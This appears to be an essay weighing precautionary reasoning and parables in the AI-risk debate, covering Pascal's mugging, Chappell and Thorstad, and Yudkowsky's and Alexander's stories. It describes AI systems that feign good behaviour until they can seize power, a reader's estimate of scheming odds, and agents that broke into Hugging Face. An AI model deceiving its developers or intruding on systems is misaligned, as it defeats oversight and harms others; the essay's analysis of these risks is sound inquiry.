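Gardiner thinks these conditions fit ordinary cases such as buying insurance and explain what people disagree about in climate policy. They also show why the case for stopping AI development isn't a simple matter of precaution. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases cares a great deal about the gains above the guaranteed minimum, so the second condition fails for her. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, doubts that any single rule can capture precaution and points instead to the varied practices people use in navigation.

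Steel requires anyone who invokes precaution to state a rule of the form "if there is a threat of a certain harm, and knowledge of a certain quality, then take a certain precaution." The rule must also be consistent and efficient. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains, consistency means that the rule must not also recommend against its own precaution, and efficiency means preferring cheaper precautions.

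Steel answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis by requiring consistency, which means that a rule can't recommend both an action and its opposite. He would reject the rule "if anyone can imagine a technology killing a million people, ban it" because it fails this test for nuclear power. People can imagine a meltdown that kills a million, but they can also imagine the ban killing a million through extra air pollution from coal. Steel would have the regulator raise the required standard of knowledge only until the rule favours one side. This removes the paralysis, but the regulator must still judge which of the two scenarios has better evidence behind it.

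### Arguments from mere possibility

Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle, despite their disputes, seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. The two are hard to tell apart when nobody can offer a probability. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls an argument that rests only on what may happen a "mere possibility argument". His *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* proposes a systematic way to appraise such arguments in debates about nanotechnology, where specific knowledge helps less than usual. His *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011) sets out five steps, and Drexler's self-replicating machines are a convenient test case for them.

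The first step is to look for opposing possibilities. Replicators might consume the living world, but they might also clean up pollution. The second is to ask scientists to make each possibility more specific or refute it, for instance by working out how much energy a replicator would need and where it would get it.

The third step is to check whether the same action could equally well have the opposite effect, and whether the same harm could equally well come from not acting. If either is true, the argument gives no reason to prefer one choice. The worry about dropping a pencil, which Ord and colleagues dismissed, fails this way. The worry about grey goo is stronger, because it's hard to see how refusing to build replicators would make them escape.

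Fourth, Hansson asks how serious the surviving arguments are. A possibility deserves more attention if it involves something new, has effects with no limit in space or time, and interferes with a complex system such as the climate. An escaped replicator would meet all three criteria, so it would deserve much more attention than a new paint made with ordinary nanoparticles.

The last step is hypothetical retrospection, in which people imagine looking back from each possible outcome and look for a decision they could defend in all of them. The 1976 suggestion to make the swine flu vaccine but store it does fairly well on this test. Officials could have defended it if the pandemic never came, and probably also if it did, provided they could have distributed the vaccine fast enough.

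These tests rule out a lot of nonsense without requiring a probability estimate. They don't determine how much anyone should give up to avoid a possibility that passes them all. To decide that, people usually go back to multiplying probabilities by stakes.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probability by stakes can go badly wrong when the stakes have no limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", and in his version a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells it as a conversation between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that people should bet on the existence of God.

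The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring back double the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses again at ten times the contents, but admits there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man is honest. So the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, and that he thinks the man is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

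The mugger now claims to have magic powers from the Seventh Dimension that let him grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000, and sets no upper limit on their total value. He thinks there is a one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) chance that the mugger has these powers, and a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will also keep any promise he makes that night, however generous.

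Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day, and he puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be a fair bet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 100 days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

The cost is one day and the stake is 10¹⁸ days, so C/L, the threshold for paying, is 10⁻¹⁸. Pascal's probability is 10⁻¹⁶, a hundred times higher. If he had said 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have promised more days, so anyone who reasons this way can be robbed by someone who promises a large enough reward.

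*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Dylan Balfour, replaces the mugger's magic with research on the future of humanity. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years with an average of a billion people on it, about 10 quadrillion people could still be born. An action that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would create 10,000 lives on average. The arithmetic is much the same as in the mugger's offer, but many people who would laugh at the Seventh Dimension find this version harder to dismiss.

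One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 in 10 quadrillion. The probability in Pascal's case falls below all three, though it is only five times smaller than Monton's. The problem with any cut-off is that people can divide a large risk into small ones. Driving 500 miles brings roughly a 1 in a million chance of death. A driver who ignored that risk on every trip would never wear a seat belt, yet if she drove 12,500 miles a year for 50 years, she would take it 1,250 times, a total risk of about 1 in 800.

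A second response is to cap the value of any outcome. If no outcome could be worth more to Pascal than a trillion happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day. But as outcomes approach the cap, further improvements add almost no value. If losses are also capped, a person near that cap would be almost indifferent between an enormous catastrophe and one twice as large.

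The third response is to lower the prior as the promised stakes rise. Pascal started out doing this, when he found 20,000 livres less believable than 100. His mistake was to agree on a single probability for any promise before hearing it. If he had made his probability fall a hundredfold whenever the reward rose a hundredfold, the mugger would have gained nothing by raising the offer. One decent reason to do this is that a liar can promise a huge reward as easily as a small one. Robin Hanson has suggested another: in a world with enormous numbers of people, very few can be in a position to decide the fate of all the rest. This response seems the most promising of the three, as long as evidence can still overcome the low prior. An astronomer's warning that an asteroid will kill billions should also start with a low prior, but a few weeks of measuring the asteroid's orbit could easily outweigh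 it.

### Chappell and Thorstad on earning a probability

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time, and that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Because nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it, he thinks the risk deserves urgent research and some precautions, though he doesn't say which. He is addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

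The calculation also needs the chance of disaster if superintelligence arrives, because a lack of confidence in survival could mean a 1% risk or a 50% one. If that chance is 10%, and the chance of superintelligence arriving is 1%, the overall risk is 0.1%, or an expected 8 million deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. Precautions that removed a tenth of that risk would save 800,000 lives on average. At $1 million a life, they would be worth up to $800 billion, without counting anyone not yet born. That would justify a large research programme, but not a policy that costs the world several trillion dollars.

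A sceptic who commented on the essay rejected the 1%. He thought the chance in any given decade was far lower and that the current kind of AI was not on the way to superintelligence. He pointed out that in 1843, when progress must have felt very fast, Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of Charles Babbage's computing machine, and that the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. Chappell answered that people in the 1840s could reasonably have been 99% sure of hitting an obstacle and still left 1% for continued rapid progress. He would also give more weight to decades in which progress surprises almost everyone and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. Even Ball expects so much of AI by about 2030 that the 1% is probably the easiest part of the argument to accept.

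In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, from December 2025, David Thorstad objects to the broader habit of answering a demand for evidence by saying that a claim surely deserves some nontrivial probability, and that the stakes are high enough for that to suffice. The essay answers a different piece by Chappell, about the "time of perils", the hypothesis that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Arguments that appeal to vast future populations need something like this hypothesis. If the risk stayed at 10% a century, humanity could expect to survive only about nine more centuries, and preventing extinction today would save far fewer future people than these arguments assume.

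Chappell wrote that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Suppose we should have 99% confidence in a model of the future in which a project is worth 1, and 1% confidence in a model in which it is worth a million. The project's expected value is about 10,000, and almost all of that comes from the model that is probably wrong.

Thorstad replies that anyone can name high-stakes possibilities. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he might give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Rival claims about the future can't all be true, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. The versions of the time of perils that produce the largest values also combine several bold claims. Existential risk must be roughly 10% to 20% this century, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more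 within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million years or longer. Thorstad sees no reason to give such a combination a starting probability anywhere near 1%, and wants people to argue for the number they choose.

He adds that each use of the move greatly reduces a project's expected advantage. If a project looks a million times better than its rivals, but its supporters defend three separate assumptions by giving each a 1% chance, the combined chance is one in a million, which cancels the advantage.

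Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works, and to show that calling a hypothesis "inconclusive" or "probably false" isn't enough to dismiss it. He said he had also allowed for possibilities that cancel each other out, and he thinks the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols. He also doesn't accept that his opponent's priors should be the default until someone argues successfully against them.

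Both seem right about their main point. A 1% chance of something enormous matters, so a critic has to show more than that it is unlikely. But at most a hundred rival hypotheses can have a 1% chance each, so the number needs support. For AI, people can at least try to provide that support. A commenter under Chappell's first essay starts from a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, given that it is possible in principle and that companies will spend trillions of dollars on it. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% a decade, which he cuts to 0.5% to be cautious. The 25% is still a judgement, and people dispute whether such numbers mean anything, but a critic can see the assumptions behind it.

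### When the probabilities are not tiny

Many of the people most worried about AI, including Alexander and Carlsmith, don't rely on small probabilities. Even the lower end of Alexander's range, one in five, is a bigger risk than a round of Russian roulette, and no sensible cut-off would exclude it. A sceptic who calls their argument a Pascal's mugging has misunderstood it. She may well think their probabilities are much too high, but that is a disagreement about the evidence.

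Even when a risk is large, any one person or project may not be able to do much about it. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. Counting only people alive today, that comes to about $12,500 per life, which is cheap by the standards of most safety rules. But the chance of success is small, right at Condorcet's cut-off. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting, which people have good reason to do even though a single ballot almost never decides an election.

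At a probability of one in five, almost any precaution that worked would pass the simple test of C/L. The dispute is then about the terms that test leaves out. Ball's fear that licensing would concentrate power, for example, is about a large M with an unknown q. Someone who fully accepted Alexander's estimate could still share that fear, and could also oppose licensing because she expected it to remove very little of the danger.

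## Parables told against dismissing a risk

Some people never weigh the drawbacks of a precaution against the size of a danger, because they think a general rule lets them dismiss the danger. They may say that nothing has gone wrong so far, or that people have worried needlessly before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander often reply with a story that applies the same rule to a case where almost anyone can see it fail. Such a story can show that the rule is unreliable, which is useful if people rely on it, but it can't show that AI is dangerous, because a bad argument that AI is safe may still have a true conclusion.

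### The Ponzi scheme

In a 2024 dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks the rule that whatever has happened so far will continue, and that expecting anything else is unscientific. In it, a spokesman for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated urges people to invest with Bernie Bankman. Everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of it, a gain of 20% a year. The spokesman says the next investors will get 144% too. He calls this a purely empirical forecast and dismisses every other forecast as theory.

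An epistemologist, someone who studies what makes beliefs justified, replies that the past payments and the next payments are separate facts. Nobody has observed the next payments, or that the past ones lead to them. To predict the next payments from the past ones, the spokesman has to assume something about what produces them, and that assumption is also a theory.

People can't observe Bankman's character directly and have to infer it from its effects. He may be an honest and gifted investor, or he may be running a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money. Early investors would get paid either way, because a schemer wants to attract more money. The spokesman treats Bankman's honesty as established by the data and a scheme as speculation, but nobody has observed either.

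How much the payments should reassure an investor depends on how probable they are under each theory. Suppose she first thinks honesty and fraud equally likely, and assumes that an honest manager is certain to pay 144% and that a fraud has a 50% chance of lasting another two years. Four successful two-year periods would then raise her probability of honesty to about 94%. But hardly anyone can earn 20% every year. If she instead gives an honest manager a 10% chance of doing so for two years, each payment is five times as probable from a fraud, and the same four periods lower her probability of honesty to about 0.2%.

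Bankman's name combines those of Bernie Madoff and Sam Bankman-Fried, who both went to prison for fraud. Madoff reported small, steady gains for many years. A financial analyst, Harry Markopolos, concluded that they were too steady to be real and warned American regulators several times from 2000 on. Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008.

A scientist in the dialogue still feels that the spokesman's forecast is more empirical than its rivals, at least for the next two years. The epistemologist grants that simple extrapolation is sometimes right. Physicists have measured the same mass for the electron for a century and should expect the same next year, because the electron has no known parts and no other evidence seems to bear on the question. That reasoning doesn't extend to an investment fund, which has many known parts, including the people who run it. Extrapolating only within familiar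 conditions doesn't help either, because someone has to decide which conditions count as familiar. The scientist doubts that Bankman would go on paying after a nuclear war, but can't have learned that from Bankman's past payments.

The spokesman also asks whether the next investors are certain to lose their money. The epistemologist can't say so, since a fraud might well last another two years, and the spokesman calls the theory unfalsifiable. He considers it a scientific virtue that his own forecast is easy to refute. Yudkowsky answers with a coin that one person thinks is fair and another thinks always lands heads. A single flip could refute only the second claim, but that is no reason to assume that every coin always lands heads. Similarly, a bystander who sees a man running blindly towards a cliff may not know whether the man will have gone over it in five seconds, but this uncertainty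 is no reason to prefer the more definite forecast that he will fly.

Bold theories deserve extra credit when they survive a test. If the coin lands heads ten times in a row, the result is 1,024 times as probable on the always-heads theory as on the fair-coin theory. But the spokesman's theory has never passed a test that a fraud would have been likely to fail. The coin and the cliff are a partial answer to Andreessen, who asked what would falsify the fear of AI. A theory can be vague about dates and still be right, but it should make a difference to something people can check. A theory of fraud, for example, implies that an auditor who looks for the money will find it missing.

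Yudkowsky has in mind the argument that because today's AI models treat users well and haven't wiped anyone out, much more capable models won't wipe anyone out either. One of his characters describes five stages. In the first, models are too simple for their good behaviour to reveal much. In the second, they talk openly about clumsy plans against people, and companies train them to stop. In the third, they have more coherent goals, but training can still keep them from announcing that they want power. In the fourth, they know what their developers want to see and show it to them. In the fifth, they expect to win and they act. Good behaviour in the fourth stage would be like Bankman's early payments.

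### Whether anyone argues like the spokesman

Many of Yudkowsky's readers objected that hardly anyone argues this way. One reviewer had found nobody making the argument in 2024, and later asked the language model Claude Opus 4.5 for examples. Its first concrete suggestion was a 2015 remark by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng was claiming that the worry was premature, which is a different argument. Another reader found the economist Alex Tabarrok, who compares AI to a baby and wants to know that it is dangerous "before we strangle it in the crib." Tabarrok admits that the baby might be dangerous and only wants to wait for evidence. Someone later proposed *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (Barnett et al., November 2025), but the reviewer answered that, unlike the spokesman, it doesn't reject all theoretical forecasts.

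Other readers were sure they had seen the argument often. Both groups could be right, since people say things in passing that they would never defend in an essay.

A reader who admired most of the dialogue made a more useful criticism. He or she thought it would discredit better arguments that sound similar. One of these starts from how easily developers can steer today's models. If the models had been extremely hard to steer, most people would have taken that as a bad sign for later systems. Easy steering must then be at least a weak good sign, because an observation can count as evidence only if its opposite would have counted the other way.

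This reader put the chance of scheming, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' aims, at around 25%, and expected the evidence available before any catastrophe to change the odds perhaps threefold in either direction. That would raise the probability to 50% or lower it to 10%. Someone who agrees can't dismiss the behaviour of present systems as uninformative, though the informative part is how they behave in tests that a schemer would probably fail. The attack on Hugging Face showed that their behaviour has not been uniformly good.

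Several readers also pointed out that the story is easy to judge because everyone already knows about Ponzi schemes. A sensible empiricist would compare Bankman with all the people who have offered similar returns, most of whom were cheats, and could reject the offer in a paragraph. Markopolos was himself working from data. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that it takes some theory to prefer this comparison to Bankman's own record. They are right, but most people find the choice easy because they can learn from a long history of fraud, which has no equivalent for AI systems seizing power.

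One commenter added that far more machine-learning experts doubt an AI catastrophe than economists believe in Ponzi schemes, so people would learn more by asking how the two cases differ. Yudkowsky might agree, since the epistemologist in his parable wants the two sides to stop appealing to rules and argue about how the world works.

### The alien starship

Alexander's starship parable is a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) begins by arguing that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", relatively safe under American dominance and without truly radical technological change. He thinks that AI will bring such change and that war may end the safety.

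Cowen then argues that nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of a radical technology. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He mentions the religious wars of the seventeenth century too. No one could have predicted any of this at the start, but he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

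Cowen concludes that the right response to predictions of extinction is "radical agnosticism". He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other future that people describe in detail. He suspects that people who argue about it at length talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to imagine than how a changed society might hold together. He doesn't think the danger is zero, and he has funded work on making AI systems do what people intend.

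In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander reduces Cowen's argument to the claim that nobody has any idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien ship, 100 miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody could say what would happen next, but it would be very odd to conclude that there was nothing to worry about. He then tries three versions of Cowen's argument because he can't tell what the best one is.

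In one parable, an alien ship is coming to Earth. One argument for dismissing the danger is that humanity has a low base rate of being destroyed, so people should assume it will survive unless someone makes a strong case otherwise. But no alien ship has come here before, so it isn't clear which base rate applies. The same choice between reference classes arises for AI.

Alexander's second reading is that extinction is only one of many possible futures, perhaps a hundred, so its chance is 1%. He applies this reasoning to the alien ship. The aliens might want to share their technology, study humans, buy uranium or convert everyone to their religion. They might have died long ago, or they might prefer temperatures of 800°F and be on their way to Venus. If killing everyone is one of a hundred possibilities, it has a 1% chance by this reasoning, and adding another hundred harmless possibilities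 would halve that.

The mistake is to treat every item as equally likely, when the number of items depends on how someone divided up the possibilities. A pessimist could split "the aliens kill everyone" into fifty items, one for each weapon they might use. Fifty of the 149 items, or about 34%, would then be fatal, although nobody has learned anything new about the aliens.

Cowen's claim that the risk from AI is "on a par with" other distant possibilities makes sense only if extinction is one specific scenario, even if he never counted scenarios. People who worry about AI usually think of extinction as a large class of scenarios, because many different sequences of events could lead to it. Alexander's 33% is for the whole class. Most of these scenarios could be very improbable individually, as Cowen believes, without their total probability being small.

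The third reading is that if nobody can prove a danger, people should treat its probability as zero. Alexander objects that absence of proof isn't proof of absence, and cites early statements about Covid-19 as an example of confusing the two. He argues that someone who can't prove a thing either way still has to make a best guess. When completely ignorant, he starts at 50%, which is a controversial rule. He also complains that a "distant possibility" could mean 1%, 10% or 33%, and that the phrase lets Cowen avoid both denying the risk and taking it seriously.

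### What Cowen can say in reply

Alexander leaves out what is probably Cowen's best argument. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He thinks the calm period is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty whether or not they develop AI, and the question is whether they get anything in return. AI might help with other existential risks, and he would rather the United States led its development than China. He doesn't believe countries could agree to stop together.

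This argument compares two risky choices rather than inferring safety from ignorance, so it can favour going ahead even if the danger is substantial. Suppose there is a 10% chance of disaster if a country develops AI, and an 8% chance if it holds back, because a less careful rival might build it instead. Holding back would remove only two percentage points of risk, and the lost benefits might outweigh that. The starship parable doesn't test this reasoning, because nobody in it has to choose whether to build the ship, and nobody gives up anything by preparing for it.

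But Cowen needs forecasts to make the comparison. If holding back would lower the risk from 10% to 1%, his argument would be much weaker. He has to predict what China will do, whether countries can cooperate, and whether AI will reduce other dangers by more than the danger it adds. He says nobody can predict medium-term effects of a radical technology, and these are such effects. He could say he knows them only roughly, but people who worry about extinction could say the same about their forecasts.

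Predicting a technology's effects on history is also different from predicting the failure of a particular machine. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* points out that engineers don't need to know what nuclear power will do to society to show in advance that a certain plant design might melt down. This is a good reply to Cowen if the danger from AI is mostly a technical failure soon after someone builds a dangerous system. It works less well for a gradual loss of human control over decades, which depends on politics and economics as well as engineering. Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models.

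Cowen later put more weight on the burden of proof. According to the episode description he quotes in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need a more convincing case. He also thought they were too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. The starship parable does little to answer this argument, because someone can worry about an uncertain danger and still demand a good argument before giving a government new powers.

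### The coffee argument

In 2024 Alexander attacked the simpler inference that because a past fear came to nothing, the fear of AI will too. He said very smart people kept presenting this argument to him as though it should convince him. His main example was an online thread about coffee, which people once considered a threat and now drink without worrying.

He tests the inference by arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because a foolish person once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. Nobody would accept this, but the coffee argument has much the same form. Both draw a conclusion about one thing from a person's mistake about something unrelated.

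Alexander looked for a better argument behind such dismissals. People may mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also use the argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or they may mean that every prophecy of the end of the world has failed. But people who warned of overpopulation expected mass deaths, not the end of humanity, and disasters on that scale have happened, including the Black Death and the Second World War.

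Alternatively, the coffee story may be meant to remind listeners of other needless panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But a listener can just as easily recall tobacco, leaded petrol and the addictive painkiller OxyContin, which people should have feared much sooner. These examples can guide her only if she knows which kind of mistake is more common. Alexander thinks nobody has worked this out and perhaps nobody could. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since Mazur's study of 31 controversies was a decent attempt. In that study, 13 of the 31 warnings proved false, which gives little reason to ignore a new one.

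How the speaker found the example also matters. Suppose a listener is unsure whether 20% or 80% of public alarms are false. An alarm picked at random is four times as likely to be false if the rate is 80%, so a false one is some evidence for the higher rate. But if someone searches through 31 alarms for a false one, the chance of finding at least one is about 99.9% if the rate is 20% and practically 100% if it is 80%, so the listener learns almost nothing. People who bring up coffee or tobacco have nearly always searched for their example in this way.

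Alexander admits that he once enjoyed an argument of the same kind. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander took this as a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But put unkindly, the argument is that people were wrong to call something impossible before, so they may be wrong about superintelligent AI. Someone could reply that people also called perpetual motion machines impossible and were right.

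Both stories are reasonable replies to someone who treats other people's opinions as conclusive. Rutherford is a relevant counterexample for someone who is certain that superintelligence is impossible because a famous scientist says so, and coffee is one for someone who is certain that AI will be a disaster because so many people are afraid of it. Each story should make the listener less confident in that kind of evidence, but it doesn't justify the opposite conclusion. Alexander doubts that even this use achieves much, because few people claim to be absolutely certain, and he thinks it uncharitable to assume that an opponent does.

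A sceptic might also say that coffee is only the first piece of evidence in a longer argument. Nobody can list all the evidence in every conversation, and it is fair to make one good point and invite the other side to produce a better one. But the point has to be relevant. A general who says he has three times as many soldiers as his enemy has said something important about who will win, even if he leaves out the weather. The history of coffee isn't relevant to AI in this way unless someone can say what the two have in common.

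Coffee isn't a very good example of a groundless fear. Some rulers feared coffee houses because people went there to talk about politics. Charles II of England ordered them to close in December 1675, but withdrew the order within a few weeks after protests. Thirteen years later a revolution deposed his brother, James II. It's debatable how much the coffee houses contributed, but Charles was right that his opponents met there.

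### The doctor and the rising dose

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander tells of a doctor whose warnings proved wrong until a dose of 1,000 mg killed the patient. He uses the story to attack the rule that someone whose warnings have often been wrong no longer deserves a hearing, and applies it to several real disputes. Some commentators noted that Russia hadn't started a world war when Ukraine received rocket launchers, longer-range missiles and fighter jets, and concluded that it was safe to send anything. Some critics of SB 1047 said that safety advocates had worried about each generation of AI models and had been wrong every time.

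He also gives the example of Fidel Castro, who died in 2016 at 90. Anyone who announced every January that Castro might die that year would have been wrong until then, but those failures were no reason to think him immortal or to stop using life tables to estimate his chance of dying.

False warnings should still cost a warner some trust, and more of it if he gave a high probability of harm. Suppose a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that the warner is right and that the drug is harmless at any dose. If he gives each dose a chance q of causing harm, then after n safe doses her probability that he is right should be:

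(1 − q)ⁿ / [(1 − q)ⁿ + 1]

| Chance of harm he gave each dose | After 1 safe dose | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 44% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | Almost zero |

After ten safe doses, someone who warned of a 2% risk per dose keeps most of his credibility, but someone who warned of 20% should have lost most of his, even though he may sound moderate. Listeners should update their own estimates in the same way. Alexander imagines someone who thinks a disaster almost impossible but compromises on 45% because she respects a warner who says 90%. After three safe trials, her estimate should fall to 0.09%.

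In the table, every dose is equally dangerous, but in the story the dose keeps rising. A patient who keeps surviving can therefore be right to trust the doctor's theory less and yet be in more danger from the next dose. Suppose the doctor is 90% sure that a fatal dose lies somewhere among the next ten, and thinks it equally likely to be any of them. The first dose then has a 9% chance of killing the patient. If the patient survives nine doses, the doctor should be only 47% sure that there is a fatal dose among the ten. But if there is one, it must be the tenth, so the chance that the next dose kills is also 47%, about five times the chance for the first dose.

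A sceptic can object that the parable assumes what people disagree about. Alexander's list of things that have to happen eventually includes the drug becoming toxic and Castro dying, but for AI it includes only becoming powerful. He adds that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. Few sceptics today would dispute that, but a technology can help criminals without being able to kill everyone. A sceptic may accept that each generation of models can do more harm than the last, yet expect the harm to level off far short of extinction. Anyone who disagrees needs a causal argument, like Carlsmith's, for why it wouldn't.

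Warnings about AI can also be hard to score. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, out of concern that people would misuse it. The company released the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics often cite this as a false alarm. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 90%, it should have lost a lot of credibility, but it gave no number. It had also described the delay as partly an experiment in how to release such models.

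The story also leaves out what the patient gains from the drug. Real patients usually take an experimental drug because they are ill. If this one had obeyed the first warning, he would have gone without three safe doses that might have helped. Because the doctor never says what evidence would satisfy him, his advice would also have kept the patient from learning that those doses were safe.

Doctors who test a new drug usually begin with a very small dose, watch for side effects, and raise the dose only if the volunteers stay well. A sceptic could say that AI companies should do the same, and many people who are worried about AI would agree. This method works as long as trouble shows up in a mild form first. In March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy men a drug called TGN1412, at a five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. Within hours all six were critically ill.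 They survived, and the experts who investigated the trial recommended leaving more time between volunteers.

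## Parables told against alarm, and how to test any parable

Sceptics have their own parables, which they use to defend rules about when a listener may refuse to be alarmed. Four well-known ones involve an alien landing, a dragon, a cult and Mars. Most people who worry about AI would accept a mild form of these rules but deny that their arguments break them.

### The alien landing

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how readers would respond if the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth in the next ten years. Readers would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people have forgotten, in the debate about AI, that a probability has no authority by itself. Most probabilities come from some sound method, as an insurer's do, so even a guess tends to look well founded when it is given as a number.

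Their second story addresses the reply that a number can be credible because of who gives it. A forecaster who is very good at calling elections announces, without any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor say this would not change our beliefs, because skill with elections needn't extend to aliens. That is slightly too strong. A listener might reasonably wonder what had persuaded someone so careful, but she would then ask the forecaster, and the rule requires only that she ask.

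Worried people can reply that they do give reasons. Carlsmith published six steps and explained his probability for each, so readers can reject his reasoning if they find it weak. The alien forecast is absurd because nothing in the story supports it. If several observatories were tracking an approaching ship, as in Alexander's parable, 80% might be sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection is that the reasons people give about AI don't lead to any particular number. They argue for that separately, and the alien story doesn't support it.

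### The dragon in the garage

In *The Dragon In My Garage*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagines telling a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor sees only a ladder, empty paint cans and an old tricycle, so Sagan explains that the dragon is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the dragon floats. An infrared sensor won't detect the fire, which gives off no heat, and spray paint won't stick, because the dragon has no body. Sagan asks how this dragon differs from no dragon at all, and argues that nobody should believe a claim if its holder has an excuse ready for every test.

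People quote the rest of the passage less often. Sagan next supposes that footprints appear in the flour while the visitor watches, the sensor goes off the scale, and the paint reveals a jagged crest. Even a sceptic would then have to accept that something was there. In another version, footprints appear only when no sceptic is looking, and someone could have faked them. Sagan tentatively rejects that dragon but stays open to better evidence.

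A sceptic might apply the rule to Yudkowsky's claim that a dangerous AI system would hide its intentions. One reply is that Sagan's dragon is supposed to be in the garage now, whereas Yudkowsky is mainly warning about systems that nobody has built, so both sides should expect to find no such system today. Researchers have also looked for early signs of danger and found some, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A sceptic can fairly say that these are signs of a much smaller danger. But the rule does apply to anyone who treats bad behaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence of concealment. To satisfy it, they have to say beforehand which results would reassure them.

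### The strangers in robes

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagines strangers in funny robes coming to the door. They say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". After an hour of conversation, their case seems airtight. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the householder's experience suggests that they belong to a cult.

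Cegłowski calls judging the argument on its merits the inside view, and judging it by its form and the people who make it the outside view. He uses both terms more loosely than forecasters do. He argues that people should distrust a strange argument from a group that behaves like a cult, even if they can't refute it. He used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night through the forests of Vermont, and sometimes became convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites Scott Alexander, who as a young man believed each crank history he read, and then each rebuttal. Alexander eventually noticed that the histories contradicted one another, and decided that he was too easily persuaded to trust his own judgement of them. For someone so easily persuaded, finding an argument convincing is very weak evidence that it is right.

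The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, answered the talk in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. MIRI thinks a useful argument against a claim should work better if the claim is false than if it is true. Mocking a clown who says 2 + 2 = 5 fails this test, because the mockery works just as well on a clown who says 2 + 2 = 4. Showing that 2 + 2 = 5 implies 0 = 1 passes, because 2 + 2 = 4 has no such implication.

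MIRI also imagines Norman Borlaug, whose work on crops is often credited with saving a billion lives, predicting that he would save them. Hardly anyone in history could truthfully say this, so people who relied on the outside view would have dismissed him. MIRI can accept a method that misses every such "first" when experiments are cheap, but considers this a fatal flaw when they aren't.

Cegłowski could accept all this, since someone who ignored everyone promising to save a billion lives would be right nearly every time. MIRI recommends studying the arguments more closely, but that is little help to someone who is too easily persuaded by arguments. He would do better to ask several people who disagree with each other, or to find a prediction he can check soon.

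### Overpopulation on Mars

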